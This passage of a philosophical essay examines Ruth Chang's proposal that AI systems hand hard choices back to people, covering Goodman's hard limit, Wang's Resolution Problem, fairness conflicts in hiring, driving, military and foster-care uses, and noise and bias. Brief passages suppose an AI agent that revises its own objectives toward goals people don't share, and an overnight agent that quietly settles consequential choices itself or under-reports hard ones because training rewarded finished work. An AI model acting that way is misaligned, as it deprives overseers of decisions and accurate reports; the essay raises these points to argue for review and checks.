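Chang sees part of this difficulty. In a note to the draft, she concedes that a machine with perfect foresight would need to pause only so that people could catch up and make the commitment. She thinks the pause would still matter because people should be in charge of their own values, just as they should reach their own moral conclusions even if they sometimes get them wrong. This is a better reply, and it would appeal to someone who doubts that commitments create reasons. But it is a claim about who should decide, so it returns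 to the argument from agency and has the same limits.

Real predictions are also sometimes wrong, and changing the weights because of a wrong prediction would affect C, D and everyone after them. This is a practical reason to wait that doesn't depend on a theory of the will.

### If people may drift, why not the machine?

Drifting is a bigger problem for Chang than prediction is. She says people may rationally drift, and a committee that drifts toward A creates no new value. If the machine had instead chosen A for A's productivity, without changing any weights, the firm would have the same employee and values as it does when the committee drifts.

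Her published remarks suggest three replies. The first is that machines cannot exercise the power to create reasons. This is true on her view but irrelevant here, because drifting doesn't use that power. She also told Cherwell that drifting would be a shame, which is a reason to encourage commitment but does not show that someone who would drift anyway loses much by letting a machine choose. Finally, she told Yeoh that people who cannot yet commit should tentatively try one option, because they may find out what they can stand behind. They can also learn this from an option that a machine picked, if they pay attention and can still change course.

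A better reply is that the machine starts without information about whether the person would drift. If it settles the choice, it takes away the person's chance to commit, and they may never notice they had one. This justifies asking, at least the first time, but the reply no longer applies once someone has said they don't care about that kind of choice. Chang herself drifts into haircuts. "I can treat the options as if they were equally good", she says in *how to think rationally*, whereas a fashion model has to commit to a style because it expresses something about who he is. A machine that booked Chang's next haircut without asking wouldn't obviously wrong her.

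The objection therefore holds for choices that people have knowingly given up. A sensible version of the design would let people say which hard choices they want back and change their minds.

Some people may also want to be spared a choice they care about deeply. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we can sometimes welcome autonomous machines leaving nobody clearly responsible for an outcome. Someone who has to choose which of two patients gets the last bed might reasonably disagree with Chang's view that hard choices are precious opportunities.

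### Could a machine commit for itself?

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots cannot do what Chang asks of people. People can bind themselves by promises, contracts and commitments because they have authority over their own lives. A robot ends up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy for others to respect.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that designers cannot commit on the robot's behalf either. If engineers program a robot always to prefer one option to another, it no longer treats that choice as hard. The engineers may also lack the standing to decide. Only a meeting can make the meeting's decisions, and nobody can make them beforehand. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare designers who try to decide in advance with someone who builds a faulty voting machine and so exercises power, but not the voters' power. A user could commit in real time,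 for instance if a delivery robot stopped and phoned them, though the robot would then be less autonomous.

This criticism also applies to Chang's own procedure. When the committee commits to productivity in choosing between A and B, it settles the choice between C and D in advance, much as an engineer would. Chang can answer that the committee has the standing to speak for the firm and that it committed to a value, which also applies to later applicants. But this answer becomes weaker the more the later cases differ from the one the committee discussed.

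Wang reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Chang's theory of reasons. Even an agent that could identify hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation where there was none before, which requires the agent to revise its own objectives. Tossing a coin or switching off all but one evaluator in the ensemble doesn't count. Some systems already modify their reward models to a limited extent, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang takes it as a fact that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives as autonomously as people do.

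One argument for building such an agent is that sometimes nobody has time to ask a person and a random pick seems wrong. Wang adds that randomizing cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If people ever want to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, the agent will have to resolve the choice itself. Wang admits that this is a big "if", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI can be accountable at all.

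The case against it is easier to make. An agent that revises its objectives may end up with goals that people don't share. It needs to revise them only within bounds, but Wang thinks the line between bounded and full autonomy may be very fine. Its decisions would also become harder to explain, because its objectives could change between decisions. Perhaps people should make some trade-offs even if a machine could. Wang leaves the overall verdict open.

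Solving the Resolution Problem would not be enough for Chang's purposes. Even if an AI system really could commit itself to productivity, the commitment would be the system's own, and the firm would still not have made one. Similarly, a child has not committed to medicine just because their parents sincerely believe in it.

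## Where handing choices back is practical

Chang hopes people can use AI in areas full of hard choices if it returns those choices to them. Goodman (2021) had already used Chang's theory in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* to argue that AI cannot resolve such choices and should not try.

### A hard limit or a redesign

Goodman starts from the fact that training a machine-learning system requires an objective function, a formula that turns everything good and bad about a result into one number. A single number cannot represent parity, so a system that works by maximizing one cannot resolve a choice between options on a par. Goodman infers that some ambitions for AI are impossible no matter what engineers achieve, such as DeepMind's stated goal to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else".

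The main example is a choice that comes up while building a system. A firm wants software that recommends job applicants and is fair to men and women. Goodman cites a survey of more than twenty-one definitions of fairness in machine learning. Demographic parity, which is unrelated to Chang's parity, requires the software to recommend the same share of men and women. Equalized odds requires the same rates of true and false positives for both.

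These fairness conditions can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. Software that recommends exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalized odds, but it recommends 50% of the men and 20% of the women. To recommend 35% of each group, it must turn down at least 15 qualified men and recommend at least 15 unqualified women. Goodman also cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three other fairness conditions generally cannot all be met at once, even approximately.

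Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that people must commit to one. The conflict between definitions doesn't establish this by itself, because two options can each be better in some respect while one is clearly better overall, as Wang points out about Pareto fronts. Whether two definitions are on a par probably depends on what the software is for. A hospital that screens for cancer, for example, may have good reason to care most about catching the disease equally often in men and women.

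Goodman accepts that engineers can build a definition of fairness into an AI system once people have committed to it. Goodman also grants that we could keep using the standard model of choice where it fits if we could reliably tell when an agent faces a hard choice, but sees no obvious way to tell in advance.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang mentions Goodman's hard limit and replies that hard choices "require a new approach to AI design", which her redesign attempts to provide. An ensemble that keeps several sets of weights, as Wang suggests, already avoids reducing the options to one number. The remaining limit is that a machine cannot make the commitment for us, and Chang agrees.

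In her 2021 essay for the *New Statesman*, Chang was less sure that a redesign would work. She described three paths. The best was to develop AI that respects parity and the values people create by choosing. If that failed, she argued, we should use AI as "an enhanced calculator" and not let it make any of our decisions. The third, which she thought we were already on, was to hope vaguely for a good balance of risks and benefits.

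Her later work changes two of these. The 2024 chapter calls confining AI to advice unrealistic, which leaves no safe fallback if the redesign fails. In the essay, she also hoped that we could "safely outsource many of our decisions", but the 2025 draft says that AI that makes room for hard choices will never be fully autonomous.

Downes, commenting on the essay, objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That may be true, but a system that weighs many considerations can still have to rank one option first.

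### Five possible uses

How practical it is to hand a choice back depends on how much time there is, how often the system must ask, and whether the person it asks will be affected by the result.

| Use | Time available | Number of decisions | Who mainly bears the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal decision app | Days or months | Few | The user | Prototype under way |
| Hiring | Days or weeks | Many applicants, few posts | Applicants and the firm | Main focus of the Oxford toy models |
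| Sentencing and foster care | Days or weeks | Many | Defendants, children and families | Examples only |
| Military command | Minutes to weeks | Varies | Troops and civilians | Separate project at an early stage |
| Driving | Fractions of a second | Constant | Passengers and other road users | Example only |

Handing a choice back is easiest in the app. Someone deciding whether to change careers has time to think, makes few such decisions, and will live with the result, so an extra question adds little burden. Hiring also leaves time to deliberate, but the committee decides about other people.

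The military project, which is separate from the UK-funded work on the Parity Model, involves senior military leaders from the US Department of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law. Goodman leads the team, which includes Chang, Stuart Russell, Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College and the computer scientist Ryan Lowe. The team wants to develop personalized algorithms that recognize the hard choices senior commanders face in war games and in the field. The algorithms would help commanders work through these choices based on values instead of preferences or command protocols. The team also hopes to find out how American and British military decisions differ.

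Goodman, who is leading this project, has previously argued for a hard limit. An algorithm that flags a hard choice for a commander stays within that limit as long as the commander makes the choice. War games are the more promising setting because the players can stop to discuss a flag, while a commander under fire may have no time to read one.

Driving is at the other extreme. Chang's 2021 example is a car that swerves to avoid a fox, exposing its passenger to a slight risk of death. According to Wang, the software in such cars usually scores the possible paths at every time step by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the best one. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and nobody claims that they express a defensible view about who should bear which risks.

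If a self-driving car chose a path ten times a second and one choice in ten thousand were hard, it would hand control to a passenger between three and four times an hour. The passenger would have a tenth of a second each time, which is too short for anyone to commit to an option.

### The cost of asking

Wang thinks that constantly handing choices back to people would defeat the purpose of automation in algorithmic trading, and probably in healthcare and the military. People often build these systems so that they don't have to make the choices themselves. An ensemble that can recognize hard choices would probably also be slower and more expensive than a single model. Chang told Cherwell that her fix would be expensive, but she considers it necessary for alignment.

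Wang also asks why AI should have to meet this standard when older software never did. Banks and other institutions have long used ordinary programs that cannot recognize hard choices, and people seem content with them, so faulting AI for the same inability looks like a double standard.

This is a fair challenge to Chang's claim that machines should face hard choices because we do, though people may have been content only because they didn't know a program had settled a hard choice. Wang concedes that the problem is more serious with AI, which is more general and less closely supervised than older software.

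Wang also gives reasons to care that don't depend on machines resembling us. If no exact weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct, a system that needs exact weights cannot be faithful to those values. We would distrust a person who never found any choice hard. A record of what people chose doesn't show whether they preferred an option or just picked it, so a machine that learns from the record may learn values those people don't have.

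In the 2025 draft, Chang accepts that her model may be too inefficient for some uses. She argues that this is how it should be, because the more hard choices an area contains, the less suitable it is for AI, even AI that flags them. But the Oxford page reports that she thinks the model could be important in areas "rife with hard choices", such as law, health and politics, which by the draft's reasoning are among the least suitable.

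The two claims can both be true if there are enough hard choices to matter but few enough for people to handle. Hiring can meet this condition. Five hundred applicants may include thousands of pairs on a par, but if the firm has one post, it makes no difference whether applicants near the bottom are on a par with each other. The committee needs to see only the hard choices among applicants who could still get the job.

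For driving, people could instead choose the rule the car follows. Wang describes a similar approach to allocating donated livers. Offering livers across a wider area gives sicker patients better access but lengthens transport, which can damage the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies, compared them on total deaths and regional differences in access, and left policymakers to choose among the best trade-offs. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it is used to rank patients whenever a liver becomes available.

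A regulator could choose in the same way among rules for how cars distribute risk between passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Chang would rightly object that general weights can go wrong in particular cases. But the regulator would at least have seen simulated results and could deliberate about the rule for months.

### Which hard choices are minor

Chang's other reply is that a machine might skip hard cases with little effect on the result. This works well for the applicants near the bottom of the list, because the firm will hire someone else either way. It is harder to apply when the choice changes the result and the question is whether that change matters.

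Besides the test of stakes, Kozlovski rejects the idea that people should keep personal choices and delegate impersonal ones, because impersonal choices can be hard too. For example, a health service may have to choose between helping the worst-off patients and helping those who would benefit most.

If a machine decides which hard choices are minor, it makes a value judgment before any person sees the case. The person affected should therefore set the threshold for handing choices back where possible. One traveler may not care which hotel an app books, while another may want to choose because the trip is a honeymoon.

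The question is more pressing for the AI agents of 2026, which can work for long periods without supervision. An agent building a recruitment website might make 2,000 choices overnight, 20 of them hard. If it halted at each hard choice, as Chang's chapter proposes, it might stop at the first and do nothing until morning. If it treated all 20 as too minor to hand back, it might decide by itself whether the site lists applicants by experience or by test score, which could influence for years whom the firm interviews.

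As a compromise, the agent could make a provisional choice, record it as hard, and keep it easy to reverse. Someone could then review the twenty choices together in the morning. The agent would halt only before a step that is difficult to undo, such as sending rejections. This departs from Chang's rule but keeps much of its purpose, because a provisional choice need not change any weights. The agent could still label too many choices minor, especially if its training rewarded finished work, so someone should also check a sample of the choices it didn't record.

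### Deciding about someone else

Chang's theory of commitment fits best when people decide about their own lives, because they live with the reasons they create. The draft treats a hiring committee that commits as acting for the firm and helping to shape what the firm stands for. Kozlovski likewise thinks a company can commit to teamwork over individual efficiency.

Foster care is more difficult. Suppose a child could live in a home near her friends or with an aunt in a distant town, and the two options are on a par with respect to her interests. If an official commits to keeping her near her friends, then on Chang's theory the official, or perhaps the agency, gains a new reason. But it is hard to see how an official's act of will could make that home better for the child.

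Chang might answer that the official acts for the child as the committee acts for the firm. But unlike a firm, a ten-year-old has a will apart from the people who speak for her. Chang's complaint about well-meaning parents who choose their child's life therefore applies to officials as well as to machines. If anyone's commitment should settle the matter, it is probably the child's, as far as she can make one.

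There are still good reasons for a person to decide such cases. A judge can hear the parties, explain the decision and answer for it on appeal. The draft also suggests that human involvement may help satisfy people who want explanations and human-made decisions. But these are reasons for having an accountable official, and they would hold even if people could never create reasons by an act of will.

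The military project raises the same problem. An algorithm personalized to a commander's values might help the commander decide with integrity, but soldiers and civilians would bear many of the consequences. Command protocols exist partly so that these people's safety doesn't depend on which officer is in charge.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz extend Chang's idea of parity from individuals to groups of stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. They use "commitment" to mean a developer's pledge to stakeholders about how a system will operate, which is closer to a promise than to commitment in Chang's sense.

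They want developers to give stakeholders ways to object throughout a system's life. One dilemma is that developers must include enough people for the result to be legitimate but also settle what to build. Another concerns what people can do once the system is running, when they need both "exit", the ability to stop using it, and "voice", a way to get it changed. If no consensus emerges and dissent persists, developers should be able to decide not to build the system.

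An unhappy job applicant can usually apply elsewhere, unless every employer uses the same software. Children in care and defendants awaiting sentence cannot go elsewhere, so having a say in the decision matters much more to them. Chang's procedure gives them no definite role, since the machine refers hard choices to the committee or court, not to the person whose case it is.

Handing choices back to groups rather than individuals creates a problem, though. Parents who want a school algorithm to favor siblings may disagree with parents who want it to favor poorer families, and each side may find the choice easy. They need a fair way to settle their disagreement, such as a vote, and nobody has to make a new commitment.

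### Bias, like cases and noise

A committee that picks whichever value favors the person it likes could hide a bias for years. Suppose it commits to productivity when the male candidate is more productive and to teamwork when he is the better colleague. Each decision looks reasonable and need not be a mistake, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares many of them.

The firm could reduce the problem by showing the committee only the candidates' profiles, such as (9, 5) and (5, 9), and revealing the names after the committee has committed. This would limit what the committee can commit to, since Chang's draft also allows it to stand behind something particular to one candidate, such as a specific kind of loyalty. A firm with Amazon's history might still reasonably accept that limit.

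Updates raise another question of fairness, because the order of cases can decide who is chosen. In the earlier illustration, the committee committed to productivity when choosing between A and B, which also settled the choice between C and D. If the committee had seen C and D first and committed to teamwork, the machine would later have chosen B over A without returning the choice to the committee, so A's chance of the job depends on who applied earlier.

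A firm may be entitled to let its values evolve in this way, but a court has less freedom. If a judge commits to deterrence between two hearings, two people convicted of the same crime in the same circumstances could receive different sentences. The second defendant could fairly complain even if each sentence was permissible on its own.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein would call such differences "noise", or unwanted variation in judgment. They compare judgments to shots at a target and count every miss of the bullseye as an error. Chang replies in the draft that a hard choice can have several bullseyes. If two foster homes are on a par, two officials who choose differently may both have judged correctly, and forcing them to agree would not make either more accurate.

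This is a good reply, but it covers only some of the variation in sentencing. If the acceptable ways of weighing deterrence against rehabilitation support sentences of three to five years, a nine-year sentence is still an error. A difference that comes from a judge's mood is also an error, even if both sentences fall within the range, because the mood is not a reason for either.

The reply also shows only that the judges were not mistaken about the merits. Equal treatment is a separate reason to reduce variation, and Chang's framework allows it as an extrinsic ground. A legal system could respect both points by making the commitment once, in public guidelines, and applying those guidelines to everyone until it changes them. That would again move the hard choice from the individual case to the rule.

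### Whether people will deliberate

Returning a choice to people does little good if they don't think about it. Unlike an ordinary recommendation, a "hard choice" flag gives a tired committee no verdict to simply agree with. But the committee in Chang's draft also receives the machine's predictions about each candidate, and it can defer to those without checking them.

People may also respond to a hard choice by playing safe. In *Making hard choices*, an October 2026 interview with Boag, Chang says she has received hundreds of letters asking for help with such choices, and that people typically lean toward the least risky option. They fear making the wrong choice, although a genuine hard choice has no wrong option. She says she did the same when she went to law school. People who write to a philosopher for help may not be typical, but a hiring committee could easily behave this way. The safe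 candidate may well be the one who most resembles the current staff, and choosing that person would bring back the bias that Chang criticizes in Amazon's software.

The draft cites a 2022 study by Kern and colleagues as evidence that people appear to trust joint decisions by humans and machines more than decisions made by either alone. That trust doesn't show that the humans deliberated, and it would be a reason for concern if committees routinely approved whichever candidate the machine listed first.
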